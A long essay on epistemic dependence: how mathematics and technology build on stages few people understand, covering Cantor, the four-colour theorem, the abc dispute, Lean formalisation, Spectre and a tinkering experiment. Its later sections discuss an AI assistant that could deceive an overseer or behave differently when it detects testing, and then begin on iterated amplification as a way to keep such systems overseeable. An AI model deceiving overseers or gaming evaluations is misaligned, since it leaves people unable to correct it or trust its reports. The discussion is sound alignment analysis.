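Philip Kitcher argued in *The Nature of Mathematical Knowledge* (1983) that the justification for today's mathematics lies in its history. He described the mathematics of any period as a practice with five parts: a language, the statements people accept, the arguments they accept, the questions they think worth answering, and their views about what proofs and definitions should be like. Mathematicians change these parts over time, and a change is rational if they have good reasons for it, such as a new method that answers questions people were already asking. *Perception, Practice, and Ideal Agents* quotes Kitcher's view that each body of mathematical beliefs is justified by an earlier one, going back to some rudimentary knowledge. Kitcher thought people first got that knowledge by handling and grouping ordinary objects.

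This is the induction from small steps, applied to justification instead of understanding. People can be justified in believing a result without ever retracing the chain behind it. A review of Kitcher's book in The New York Review of Books points out that we learn much of our mathematics by rote, and are sure of it because a teacher said so or because the arguments in a book seem right. Kitcher concluded that mathematical knowledge isn't a priori (independent of any particular experience). Roland (2019), in *Kitcher, Mathematics, and Apriority*, replies that knowledge can depend on a tradition and still be a priori. For long chains, this dependence matters more than whether the knowledge counts as a priori.

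### Numbers that worked before they made sense

In 1545 Girolamo Cardano looked for two numbers that add up to 10 and multiply to 40. No real numbers work, because two real numbers that add up to 10 have a product of at most 25. His method gave 5 + √−15 and 5 − √−15. Under the usual rules of algebra, these add up to 10 and their product is 25 − (−15) = 40. Cardano called the result subtle but useless.

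It was harder to dismiss such numbers when they produced ordinary answers. Cardano had published a formula for equations of the form x³ = px + q:

x = ∛(q/2 + √D) + ∛(q/2 − √D), where D = (q/2)² − (p/3)³.

The equation x³ = 15x + 4 has the solution 4, but here D is −121, so the formula gives ∛(2 + √−121) + ∛(2 − √−121). In 1572 Rafael Bombelli showed how this expression simplifies to 4. Multiplying out (2 + √−1)³ by the usual rules gives 2 + 11√−1, which is 2 + √−121. The two cube roots are therefore 2 + √−1 and 2 − √−1, and they add up to 4.

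Bombelli's readers could check every line of this calculation without knowing what √−1 was. A century later, Leibniz found that √(1 + √−3) + √(1 − √−3) equals √6. Huygens replied that something in this was incomprehensible to them, although both men could easily have confirmed the equation by squaring both sides.

Caspar Wessel in 1797 and Jean-Robert Argand in 1806 made sense of these numbers by picturing them as points on a plane, and this picture became standard after Carl Friedrich Gauss backed it in 1831. The number a + b√−1 is the point a units across and b units up. Multiplying by −1 rotates the plane half a turn around zero, and multiplying by √−1 rotates it a quarter turn. Two quarter turns make a half turn, which is why the square of √−1 is −1.

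This case fits Kitcher's thesis well. Mathematicians had good reason to keep using complex numbers, because anyone could put the answer 4 back into the equation and see that it was right. The case fits premise 2 of the induction less well. For more than two hundred years, people who used complex numbers could teach others to calculate with them but not to survey them. The explanation came from a later stage, and students today learn it in an early lesson. So a chain can pass through a stage that nobody fully understands and become understandable again, at least where people have another way to check the results.

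### Cantor's infinite sets

Euclid listed "the whole is greater than the part" among the notions that everybody shares. In 1638 Galileo noticed that this seems to fail for infinite collections. Every whole number has a square, so you can pair 1 with 1, 2 with 4, 3 with 9 and so on. This suggests that there are as many squares as whole numbers, although most whole numbers aren't squares. Galileo concluded that "more" and "fewer" don't apply to infinite collections.

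In the 1870s Georg Cantor proposed that two sets have the same size if we can pair off their members with none left over, which meant giving up Euclid's rule that the whole is greater than the part. By this definition, some infinite sets are larger than others. If someone claims to have a list of all the decimals between 0 and 1, we can use only 4s and 5s to write a new decimal whose first digit differs from the first digit of the first number, whose second digit differs from the second digit of the second number, and so on. The new decimal differs from every number on the list in at least one place, so the list was incomplete. No list can therefore pair every decimal with a whole number, which means there are more decimals than whole numbers.

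In 1877 Georg Cantor proved that a square has no more points than one of its sides. A patient teenager can follow the argument, but Cantor himself had trouble believing the result. His first idea was to combine a point's two coordinates, such as 0.123... and 0.456..., into the single number 0.142536... by alternating their digits. His friend Richard Dedekind found a flaw, because some numbers have two decimal forms (0.5 is also 0.4999...). Cantor repaired the proof and then wrote to Dedekind, "I see it, but I don't believe it."

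Cantor came to infinite sets through a question that other mathematicians recognised, about when there is only one way to write a function as a sum of waves. This fits Kitcher's account, but the move to infinite sets also affected the standards by which people judged it. Leopold Kronecker, who had taught Cantor in Berlin, would accept only objects that one could construct from the whole numbers in finitely many steps, and no proof of Cantor's could persuade him. His caution had some basis. In 1901 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the unrestricted use of sets, and mathematicians needed new axioms to avoid it. Most now accept Cantor's sets under such axioms, though a minority still prefers rules closer to Kronecker's.

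### Shorter routes for newcomers

Cardano's book treats thirteen types of cubic equation in thirteen chapters. He wrote equations mostly in words and didn't allow negative coefficients, so "a cube equal to things and a number" and "a cube and things equal to a number" were separate problems with separate rules. With modern symbols and negative numbers, one formula covers all thirteen types.

A good name can also help. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the geometer William Thurston gives the example of "manifold", a space that looks like ordinary flat space near any point. Before mathematicians had the word, they had to describe how to introduce coordinates near a particular solution of some equations, provided that at least one of ten determinants was not zero. Thurston wasn't sure that such names gave experts any new insight, but he thought they made communication much easier.

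Mathematicians also find new proofs of old theorems. In the 1790s the young Gauss guessed that the number of primes below a large number x is roughly x divided by its natural logarithm. Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin independently proved this, the prime number theorem, in 1896. Their proofs used complex analysis, the calculus of complex numbers, although the theorem is about whole numbers. De la Vallée Poussin's proof filled much of a memoir of more than seventy pages. Donald Newman found a much simpler proof in 1980, and Don Zagier's 1997 version of it fits on four pages. Zagier's readers still need to know some complex analysis, but so did de la Vallée Poussin's, so most of the reduction in length comes from the simpler argument.

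Mathematicians also look for new proofs for reasons other than brevity. In 1949 Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős found proofs of the prime number theorem that don't use complex analysis. These are harder for most people to follow than Newman's, but many experts had doubted that such a proof existed. Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, draws on the philosopher Yehuda Rav to explain why such work is worthwhile. Rav imagined a machine that could instantly determine whether any mathematical statement is true. Mathematicians with such a machine would no longer need proofs to establish truth, but Rav thought it would be a great loss if they stopped writing them, because proofs contain the methods and connections that people use on other problems.

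Condensing a subject can also obscure the informal ideas behind it. Thurston lists seven ways to think of a derivative, including the slope of a tangent, an instantaneous speed, and what you see when you look at a curve under an increasingly powerful microscope. He warns that the differences between them start to disappear once people write precise definitions. A group that meets regularly can preserve its informal ways of thinking, but newcomers take the written version more literally, and formal methods gradually replace the informal ones. Someone who learns a short modern proof may therefore miss ideas that its inventors found obvious.

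### Thurston's two fields

Thurston had seen both good and bad communication in his own career. He began with foliations, which divide a space into layers somewhat like the pages of a book, and proved dramatic theorems about them faster than he could write them up. Within a couple of years, people were leaving the field. Mathematicians advised students not to enter it because Thurston was "cleaning it out", and some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing it.

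Thurston denies that foliation theory had run out of interesting questions. His papers recorded conclusions but assumed a background that few readers had, and included remarks that most mathematicians found mysterious, such as "the Godbillon-Vey invariant measures the helical wobble of a foliation". He had also supposed that people mainly wanted answers, but they wanted to understand the subject themselves and to have theorems left to prove. By 1994, he thought, few people understood foliations nearly as well as specialists had at the field's height. On this account, people can lose their understanding of one stage in a chain of results even when every proof is still available.

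Thurston behaved differently with his next subject, three-dimensional manifolds. He conjectured that every three-dimensional manifold can be cut into pieces that each have one of a few standard geometries, and he proved this geometrization conjecture for a large class called Haken manifolds. Hardly anyone had the background to follow the proof. At a workshop in 1980, he could explain some parts to topologists in two minutes, but analysts needed an hour's lecture first. Other parts were quick to explain to analysts but needed the long lecture for topologists, and some parts would have taken everyone in the audience more than an hour to understand.

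So Thurston concentrated on teaching the background. Every couple of months he sent out notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people. Readers told him the notes were beautiful but that their seminar had spent three weeks working out the details of one section. He was slow to publish proofs, partly to leave room for others. In time many people learned to think his way, some found their own proofs, and the field grew. In 2002 and 2003 Grigori Perelman proved the full conjecture by a different method, as Thurston had expected someone to do.

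Critics of the policy included Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, whose 1993 article provoked Thurston's essay. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) quotes their complaint that Thurston had offered "beautiful but insufficient hints" instead of a full published proof. Thurston replied that experts had accepted the proof after he spent a lot of time explaining it to them, and that published sources now documented it. But personal explanation had limits. In *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019), a French mathematician recalls hearing Thurston lecture on a related theorem in 1984 and understanding the ideas only thirteen years later, when he and two colleagues began writing out a complete proof.

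Two episodes from one exceptional career can't show that teaching the background makes a field grow, since geometrization may have been the richer subject. *As Thurston Says* criticises drawing general conclusions from isolated quotations by famous mathematicians, whose opinions about their own practice differ and change. It examines this much-quoted essay in particular. Still, Thurston's account of foliations clearly illustrates how explaining a result to the few people closest to it may not be enough to keep it understood.

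### The four-colour theorem

The four-colour theorem is the result that four colours are enough to colour any map drawn on a plane so that neighbouring regions differ. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and according to Quanta Magazine (2023), mathematicians accepted it for over a decade before they found that it was wrong. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976, using some of Kempe's ideas and a computer.

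Appel and Haken's argument starts by supposing that some maps need a fifth colour, and takes the smallest of them. They drew up a list of 1,834 arrangements of neighbouring regions (Cook, 2026, *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof*) and showed that this map must contain at least one of them. For each arrangement, the computer then showed that a map containing it could be replaced by a smaller one, and that any four-colouring of the smaller map would give a four-colouring of the original. The smallest map that needs five colours therefore can't contain any arrangement on the list, but it must contain one, so no such map exists.

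The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that nobody could survey this proof, meaning that no mathematician could go through it from beginning to end and check it. The computer's part can't be checked this way, so our confidence in the theorem rests partly on evidence that the machine worked properly, as in an experimental science. Tymoczko concluded that accepting the theorem requires us to change what we mean by a proof.

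Paul Teller answered in 1980 that people need a proof to be surveyable so that they can check it, but that surveyability isn't part of what makes it a proof. Kempe's short argument supports Teller, since every expert could read it and it still misled them for eleven years. Computer checking has since become much stricter. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal version of the proof. In a formal proof, a computer checks everything down to the basic rules of logic (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). After such a check, there is little reason to doubt the theorem.

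Tymoczko used "survey" to mean reading and checking every step. Holding the main reasons in mind together is a different demand, which the proof only partly meets. A mathematician can easily survey the strategy just described, but nobody can say briefly why a list that works should exist at all. Thurston thought that the controversy had little to do with doubts about the theorem and came from "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof". Robin Thomas and three colleagues cut the list to 633 arrangements in the 1990s, but Thomas, in *An update on the Four-Color Theorem*, still described the theorem as not fully understood. Mathematicians are still trying to understand it, and Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) reports that another proof has given them important new insights into graphs, the networks of points and lines used to represent maps.

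### A theorem spread over ten thousand pages

People wrote nearly all of the proof that classifies the finite simple groups, and it is even harder to survey. A group is, roughly, a collection of symmetries that can be combined and undone. Simple groups are the ones that don't break down into smaller groups, much as prime numbers don't break down into smaller factors. According to the theorem, every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. The original proof runs to at least ten thousand pages, in several hundred papers by about a hundred people.

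When mathematicians understand a proof only collectively, they can come to rely on it before it is complete. Daniel Gorenstein, who organised much of the work on classifying the finite simple groups, announced in the early 1980s that the proof was finished, but one large case rested on an incomplete, unpublished manuscript. Other mathematicians relied on the theorem for two decades before Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004, in two volumes totalling about 1,200 pages.

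Few people now understand the whole plan of the proof, and most of them are old. Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon began writing a shorter and better organised version, which should still take several thousand pages. Gorenstein died in 1992, before the first volume appeared, and Lyons and Solomon have continued with new collaborators. Rewriting a proof usually makes it easier for newcomers to learn, but even this shorter version would take years to learn, and few young mathematicians have a reason to do so.

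Computers may be able to check the full proof of the classification theorem before its experts are gone. Gonthier and his colleagues finished a computer-checked proof of one early part, the odd-order theorem, in 2012. *FormaTheoria* (2026) describes an attempt to build a Lean version of the classification from the published literature, and acknowledges advice from Lyons and Solomon. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (2026) reports that the project's public list marks the odd-order theorem and another major ingredient, the Bender–Suzuki theorem, as complete. If the rest is completed, mathematicians will be able to rely on the theorem without relying on the memories of a few colleagues, but they will still need someone to explain how the parts fit together.

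### The abc dispute

Unlike in the earlier cases, the specialists closest to Shinichi Mochizuki's work on the abc conjecture have not agreed on whether it contains a proof. The conjecture concerns whole numbers that share no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. It compares c with the product of the different primes that divide the three numbers. For 3 + 125 = 128, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, and their product is 30, which is smaller than 128. According to the conjecture, c is rarely much larger than this product. More exactly, for any exponent greater than 1, only finitely many such sums have a c larger than the product raised to that exponent.

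In August 2012 Mochizuki released four papers in which he claimed to derive the abc conjecture from his "inter-universal Teichmüller theory". The papers were long, full of new terms, and dependent on many of his earlier papers. Workshops on them followed in Japan, China and Britain. In March 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent several days in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi, and concluded that it had a serious gap at Corollary 3.12 of the third paper, which states an inequality. They argued that if one consistently tracks how Mochizuki's various copies of the real numbers correspond, an extra factor appears that makes the inequality useless. Mochizuki answered that they had identified objects that his theory has to keep apart. A journal published the papers in 2021, but this did not settle the dispute.

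Project LANA (2026), a group of slightly more than ten mathematicians that includes Hoshi, has been trying to restate the disputed argument precisely enough for Lean. In the argument, Mochizuki calculates the same quantity in two ways, one direct and one that takes a long detour and allows some uncertainty. He says that the two are "tautologically equivalent", and if they are, the inequality follows. The LANA members reduced this to the question of whether the two constructions give the same map for some suitable choice along the detour. They don't have a proof that the maps are the same.

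In their interim report of July 2026, the LANA members agree that Scholze and Stix's diagram is inconsistent and that fixing it would ruin the inequality, but they don't think Mochizuki's strategy has to go through that diagram. ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) confirms that the project has suspended judgement on whether there is a proof, since the obstacle may be either a real gap or a lack of understanding among its members. Peter Woit, however, argues in *Various and Sundry* (2026) that the trouble is exactly where Scholze and Stix said it was, and that a published argument with a missing step is not a proof.

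Mochizuki (2026), in *On the Formalization of IUT*, attributes the difficulty to communication. He says the logic is simple and Lean is useful mainly for recording it in a form that others can't misread. He also says people won't study the theory until they have some confidence in it, but can't gain that confidence without studying it. However, his group's code was still a skeleton in April 2026, and LANA says the code he has shared leaves many parts as black boxes.

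Inferential distance may explain the first few years of confusion, but it is a less convincing explanation now. Some of the world's best arithmetic geometers have studied the same passage, with help from Mochizuki's own colleagues, and still can't see why the same step holds. It is more likely that the papers don't contain a proof of it. If so, this isn't an example of an advance that its discoverers couldn't explain. But for a long time outsiders couldn't tell whether the proof was missing or just hard to explain, and nobody should build on a claim that the neighbouring stage can neither follow nor check.

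### Scholze asks for help with his own proof

Scholze has also produced a proof that was hard to check. In 2019 he and Dustin Clausen proved a theorem they needed to bring the real numbers into their new approach to geometry and analysis. Scholze thought it might be his most important theorem, but the proof was so intricate that he wasn't quite sure of it, and he suspected that few others had checked the details. In December 2020 he publicly challenged users of Lean to verify it. A group led by Johan Commelin, who later joined LANA, confirmed the hardest part within six months and finished verifying the whole theorem in July 2022, finding only minor slips.

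Scholze wrote in June 2021 that he couldn't keep all the objects in the proof in his head at once, and he expected readers to have the same trouble. Lean helped by always showing exactly what remained to be proved. Commelin said he could formalise the argument while seeing only one or two steps ahead. This is good evidence that people can check a proof without holding all of it in their heads, even when they have to write the formal version themselves.

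But Scholze also learned why his proof worked. It makes a detour from the real numbers to a more complicated system built from whole numbers, and he hadn't understood why this was necessary. To fill in one step, the group had to formalise some facts about convex shapes, which have no dents. Scholze then realised that the detour turned a problem about non-convex shapes over the real numbers into one about convex shapes over the whole numbers. He found this explanation himself, while answering detailed questions from the people writing the formal proof in Lean. A finished certificate alone might have taught him much less.

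Writing formal proofs has usually been slow. One measure of the extra work is the de Bruijn factor, which Lance Fortnow's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) defines as the length of the formal proof divided by the length of the human one. It is named after Nicolaas de Bruijn, who built one of the first computer proof checkers in the late 1960s. Early measurements on textbook mathematics put the factor at about four. One of Fortnow's readers reports factors of around 1,000 for results in the theory of computation, where the formal proof must account for every movement of an imaginary machine's tapes.

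How much longer a formal proof is than the original depends heavily on what one counts. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the original proof of Fermat's Last Theorem takes up 129 pages and that the Lean version Anthropic's Claude produced in 2026 has 13 million lines. At 40 lines to a page, the Lean version is about 2,500 times as long. But the original cites a great deal of earlier work, while the Lean version had to include proofs of whatever wasn't already in Lean's library. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* mentions 30,300 theorems that Claude proved for the formalization.

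As the library grows, later proofs can cite more existing results instead of proving them again. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes a 2025 workshop where young mathematicians helped finish a Lean proof of the prime number theorem. The theorem was already more than a century old, but anyone can now cite the smaller results the group formalised.

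## Technologies that no single person understands

When mathematicians cite a theorem, they expect someone to have understood its proof. People who build on a device only need to know that it works, so technology can get further ahead of people's understanding than mathematics can.

### The layers of a computer chip

A laptop's processor contains billions of transistors, tiny switches that a voltage turns on or off. Nobody could follow what all of them do while a program runs. Engineers can still work with the chip because they organise it in layers and rely on a short description of what each layer does.

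Four transistors can make a NAND gate, a circuit whose output is off only when both its inputs are on. An engineer who knows this rule can ignore voltages. Nine NAND gates make a circuit that adds two binary digits and a carry, and 64 of those circuits chained together add two 64-digit binary numbers. That takes 576 gates, or 2,304 transistors, though real chips use faster designs. An engineer working one layer up needs to know only that the circuit adds. The instruction set, further up, is the list of commands that the processor accepts, such as "add these two stored numbers". At the top, a programmer types "total = price + tax", and another program translates this into commands from the list.

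Alex Flint's essay *Search versus design* defines an abstraction layer as an artefact together with a story about it that is both simple and accurate. Programmers who use a database, for instance, think about rows and tables, not about which bits sit where in memory. Flint argues that engineers usually arrive at such stories by alternating between building and rearranging what they have built so that a short description fits it, and rarely by studying a finished device. If they skip the rearranging, the result is like a house where electricians have kept adding cables without removing the old ones. Keeping a technology understandable therefore takes extra work at each stage.

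A student can learn all the layers of a computer in outline. Reineke's *ISA Architecture and Bad News from the Real World* lists the topics of a university course that runs from logic circuits to the instruction set and the hardware that carries it out. But the designers of a commercial processor each know only part of it in detail. Because computers are built in layers, even Newton could learn to write simple programs without knowing what electricity is, as long as he took everything below the programming language on trust.

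### When the description leaves something out

A short description has to leave things out, and the people who write it have to guess what later users will need. The instruction set, which describes what a processor does, leaves out how long the processor takes. *On the Spectre and Meltdown Processor Security Vulnerabilities* (Hill, Masters and colleagues, 2019) traces this choice to IBM's System/360 of 1964. Since then, manufacturers have counted a processor as correct if it gives the results its instruction set specifies, however long it takes. This let them build ever faster chips that still ran old programs.

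Chips became faster partly through caches and speculation. A cache is a small, fast memory that keeps copies of recently used data. Speculation means that when a program reaches a fork, the processor guesses which way it will go and starts work before it knows. If the guess is wrong, the processor throws the results away, and the state defined by the instruction set is the same as if the work had never been done. But the discarded work may have brought data into the cache, and anyone who reads that data again will get it slightly faster.

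Suppose an attacker wants to read one protected byte, a number from 0 to 255. The attacker clears 256 numbered blocks of ordinary memory from the cache and trains the processor to predict that a certain fork in the program will go one way. The next time, the fork should go the other way. The processor predicts wrong and briefly runs instructions that read the secret byte and then the block with that number. It then cancels both reads, but the block stays in the cache. The attacker times a read of each block, and the number of the fastest one is the secret byte.

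In January 2018 researchers disclosed this attack, called Spectre, and a related one called Meltdown. Meltdown works on chips that act on forbidden data before they block access to it. Billions of processors were vulnerable, even though they had done what their instruction set required. Code downloaded by a web browser could use one version of Spectre to read the browser's private data at about 500 kilobytes a second.

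Engineers had seen leaks like this before. In the 1970s, the TENEX operating system checked a password guess letter by letter and stopped at the first mistake. Attackers found a way to detect where it stopped, so they could work out the password one letter at a time. An eight-letter password then took at most 208 guesses instead of about 209 billion. But Hill and colleagues write that until Spectre, many chip designers outside the security and cryptography communities thought such leaks were at most a modest concern for private companies. In 1964, few computers ran a stranger's program next to someone else's secrets. The description of a correct processor was still the same in 2018, even though browsers by then did this on almost every web page.

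The repair was difficult because so much now depended on what the description left out. Hill and colleagues suspect that chips without speculative execution would be too slow to sell, and some of the first software fixes slowed programs considerably. Abstraction layers therefore let people build on technology they don't understand, but only as long as the descriptions they rely on leave out nothing important.

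### A wheel that got faster without getting clearer

Engineers wrote down how each layer of a chip was supposed to work, but people developed many older technologies, such as bows and kayaks, without being able to explain the physics behind them. Some researchers credit these tools to humans' unusual ability to reason about causes. Others think people mostly copied what worked and kept small improvements over many generations.

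Maxime Derex and colleagues tested the second idea in 2019 with a wheel that rolls down a sloping track one metre long. The wheel has four spokes, each with a sliding weight. Two things determine how fast the wheel descends. It spins up more easily if the weights are close to the axle, and it gets a better start if they are placed unevenly so that the wheel's centre of mass starts higher up.

The researchers put students from Lille in chains of five. Each student had five attempts to make the wheel faster, and all but the first in each chain saw the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. Students earned more if they and the next person in the chain did well. After their attempts, they answered ten questions about which of two wheels would reach the bottom first. Five questions were about the weights' distance from the axle, and five about the centre of mass.

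In 14 such chains, the average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first students to 145.7 for the fifth. The fastest possible wheel does about 154, so the chains achieved roughly 70 per cent of the available improvement. The average test score barely changed, going from 4.60 to 4.47, so the fifth students knew no more about the wheel than the first. Random guessing would have scored lower, since the test allowed more than two answers, so the students did know something about the wheel.

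In another 14 chains, students could also write down a theory of the wheel for the next person. This made no clear difference to the wheels' speed, and understanding still barely changed, although the last students did slightly better on the test if they had inherited a theory. Of the 56 students who inherited one, only 6 got a theory that covered both factors, while 15 got one about the weights' distance from the axle, 17 got one about the centre of mass, and 18 got something irrelevant. Students who inherited a theory about only one factor tried a narrower range of wheels, and did better than other students on questions about that factor but worse on questions about the other. These effects on test scores roughly cancelled out with only two factors, but Derex and colleagues expect partial theories to do more harm when a device depends on many.

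Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* quotes Olivier Morin of the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, who admired the experiment but pointed out that imperfect understanding is still understanding. The students did not tinker at random, and mostly avoided arrangements that would slow the wheel in both ways. They also had only a few attempts each, and a physics student with a few hours might have fully worked out how the wheel behaved. It is hard to imagine anyone finding the 38-microsecond correction for satellite clocks by copying and tinkering, partly because they would first have to put a satellite in orbit.

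Even so, the experiment weakens the assumption that the people at each stage can explain it to the people at the stage before. The people who improved a device may not know why it works better, and then they can give the earlier stage only a recipe. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but nobody knew how it relieved pain until John Vane and his colleagues worked out the main mechanism in 1971. If people do offer an explanation, it may be wrong or incomplete, and a listener who believes it may understand less than one who was given only the recipe.

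The wheel chains are a small example of what Flint calls search, which means trying many versions of something and keeping those that score well. Training a neural network is search on a much larger scale. Since the score doesn't depend on whether anyone can describe the result, Flint sees no reason to expect the finished network to have layers with short, accurate descriptions. That may be too pessimistic, as researchers found many familiar chess concepts inside AlphaZero. But they had to look for these concepts after training, and nobody had designed the network to make them possible to find.

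### The burden of knowledge

An abstraction layer spares people from learning what lies below it. Someone who wants to improve a layer still has to learn it. The economist Benjamin Jones argued in 2009 that this takes longer and longer, a problem he called the burden of knowledge. Inventors can respond by studying for more years or by specialising more narrowly, and narrow specialists have to work in teams.

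Jones found all three trends in US patents from the last quarter of the twentieth century. The age at which inventors got their first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade. The chance that an inventor's next patent would be in a different field fell by about 6 per cent per decade. The average patent had about 1.7 inventors in 1975 and about 2.25 by the late 1990s. Specialisation and teamwork were greater in fields with more to learn, but age at first invention hardly varied between fields. Jones attributes this to inventors in those fields narrowing their expertise instead of studying longer. In a separate study of Nobel Prize winners and great inventors, he found that the average age at which they made their most famous contributions rose by about six years over the twentieth century.

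Swedish data point the other way. Jung and Ejermo (2014), in *Demographic patterns and trends in patenting*, were surprised to find that the average age of inventors had fallen in every area of technology, although inventors had become better educated. According to Ejermo and Jung (2012), a working paper with the same title, the data cover about 80 per cent of inventors with Swedish addresses in European patent records from 1985 to 2007. They suggest that this may be because knowledge needs renewing more often, new technologies have opened up opportunities, or people have become more willing to patent. Greater willingness to patent could lower the average age without anyone reaching the frontier sooner. The average age of all inventors is also a different measure from the age at first invention, so both findings could be right.

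In *against the burden of knowledge*, Maxwell Tabarrok argues that new theories sometimes make older knowledge unnecessary, as when Copernicus's successors no longer needed Ptolemy's epicycles. Tools also let people use knowledge they don't have. A biologist can use an electron microscope without being able to build one, and someone starting a software company can buy a laptop without studying chip design. Tabarrok thinks badly run academic institutions could explain why researchers are older and teams are larger, for example because funders prefer cautious, labour-intensive projects.

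A reader of the essay replied that Ptolemy is an extreme case. Schools still teach Newton's mechanics before Einstein's, and anyone who proposes a new theory has to master the old one to show that the new one is better. Problems in universities also explain trends in patents less naturally, since many patents come from companies. Tabarrok is more convincing about tools. A person can work at the frontier of one field and know almost nothing about the equipment they use. This lightens the burden of knowledge considerably, but they must then take a great deal on trust.

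### Knowing through other people

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that experts, like everyone else, rely on claims they can't check themselves. Suppose A has evidence for a claim and B has none, but B has good reason to think A has looked into it properly. Hardwig holds that B is rational to believe the claim, even if B couldn't follow A's evidence. Otherwise people would become less rational as their society learned more, since each of them could check a smaller share of what it knew.

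Hardwig's main example is a particle physics paper from 1983 with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. Five groups then went through more than two million pictures to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. One of the physicists told him that many of the authors would not know how the team got a given number in the paper. All the authors were experimenters, so none of them could have revised the theory if the results had required it. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the equipment.

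Hardwig reduces this to a chain of five people. A knows one fact and B knows another. C takes A's word for the first fact and draws a conclusion from it. D takes C's conclusion and B's fact on trust, combines them to reach a final result, and tells E. Nobody has all the evidence, and Hardwig sees two possible answers to whether anyone knows the final result. Either D and E know it without having the evidence, and perhaps without fully understanding it, or only the community knows it and they should say "we know" instead of "I know". He suggests that the second answer may be easier to accept, because it preserves the idea that knowing something requires understanding it.

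Hardwig also claims that B's reasons for trusting A are not evidence for what A claims. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects this but agrees that experts depend on one another. Almassi seems right to reject it. If an engineer's last thirty bridges are still standing, that is some evidence that the next one will stand, even for someone who can't do the calculations. But this kind of evidence requires a track record that outsiders can judge. Hardwig is more convincing when he says that laypeople can expose only the more obvious frauds, and otherwise have to ask other experts which experts are good.

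### Using, designing and explaining

Hardwig's second answer is that a community can know something that none of its members knows. Whether it can also understand something that none of them understands depends on what abilities understanding requires. De Jong and De Haro extend De Regt's test for theories to devices, calling a device intelligible to a user who can predict the typical results of operating it without trying it first. A radiologist can predict how changing the magnetic field or the radio pulses of a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner will alter the picture, but most patients cannot.

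Designers also have to choose a physical effect that could serve their purpose and find a structure that produces it. De Jong and De Haro use the quantum computer to show that this design work is different from explaining the effect. Physicists can explain the quantum effects, but engineers have yet to find an arrangement of parts that makes a large and reliable machine. In the wheel experiment, the students could improve a device they couldn't explain. De Jong and De Haro hold that every technology rests on some explanation, stated or unstated. That is hard to reconcile with the wheel experiment, unless the students' rough sense of where to put the weights counts as an explanation.

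Communities clearly use and design things, such as processors, that no member could design alone, but they are less good at foreseeing what those things will do. By 2018 security researchers had known for at least a dozen years that secrets could leak through the timing of a processor. Chip designers had known for longer exactly how speculation and caches worked. The community had nearly all the knowledge needed to discover Spectre, but that knowledge was of little use until someone combined it. By De Jong and De Haro's standard, chip makers and their customers had misunderstood an important part of their own machines the whole time. A community can understand more than any of its members, but only if the right knowledge reaches people who can see how it fits together. Systems built from people or machines that each deal with only part of a question have the same problem.

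### In charge without following the details

Perhaps people don't need to understand a technology to control it. Ministers and company directors already give orders to specialists whose work they couldn't do. The essay *What Success Might Look Like* describes a hypothetical version of this arrangement with AI systems far more capable than people. Alice runs a company whose research she can't understand. Overnight, her AI assistant, Bob, turns the latest results into models and demonstrations. In the morning, she questions him about them for a few hours, and they settle which decisions are hers to make. She thinks those decisions over at lunch.

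Alice doesn't know how the research works, but she knows what it will do to the parts of the world she recognises. If her company is building a data centre under a mountain, she can understand its purpose even if every machine inside is new to her. The essay compares her to a consumer who can't make any of the products in the house but can often tell when one is broken. When she can't judge a result, she and Bob have to reshape the problem until she can. The essay presents this as a goal to work towards, and assumes people have already solved the technical problems of making AI follow instructions.

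The main objection is that Alice cannot tell whether Bob's account leaves out something important. Consumers notice when a kettle doesn't boil, but they learned that their laptops could leak passwords only because some specialists understood processors well enough to find out. Alice has no such human specialists. The essay gives her a colleague, Charlie, who questions the AIs and gives them feedback, but it concedes that he would never catch one that meant to deceive him. It relies on other AIs to do that, including some from a different company. Alice would then have to trust those AIs, which she can check no better than she can check Bob.

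Flint's essay gives a related reason for doubt. Testing may be enough reason to trust a simple device, but Flint thinks people also have to know how a complicated one works. US aviation regulators, for example, want a description of an aircraft's subsystems as well as test flights. Flint would not trust lives to a neural network that had correctly sorted every list of numbers in its tests, because it might still fail on a longer list. This requirement is too strict as a general rule. Doctors had good grounds for prescribing aspirin before 1971, since millions of people had taken it and its effects could be observed. But tests are much weaker evidence about a system that behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

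Hardwig noticed that laypeople who doubt an expert can do little except ask whether the expert is biased, lying or protecting colleagues. These questions matter less between equals, who can test each other's arguments and will catch a dishonest colleague that way. Alice can't test Bob's arguments, so she depends almost entirely on his honesty. A consumer's kind of control may serve her well when mistakes show up in time for her to correct them, but when mistakes stay hidden or can't be undone, she is in charge only if Bob tells her the truth.

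## Iterated amplification and the claim that small steps are enough

Paul Christiano proposed iterated amplification so that people who rely on powerful AI would not have to trust it the way Alice has to trust Bob, whose research she can't judge. Under his plan, developers train an AI system only on work that its overseer can evaluate, and in every round they strengthen the overseer with copies of the system they have just trained. Each round adds only a little capability, but Christiano hopes that many rounds would produce systems far more capable than any person, with an overseer that can still evaluate their work.

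### Amplification and distillation

The first assistant, A₀, imitates a person, H. Suppose H's job is to plan clients' weeks. A₀ does this no better than H, but it works faster, and H can run many copies of it. In amplification, H divides the job among these copies and combines their results. H might ask one copy to find a time for a team meeting, another to balance the client's budget and another to order lunch. Together they produce a better plan than H could alone in the same time.

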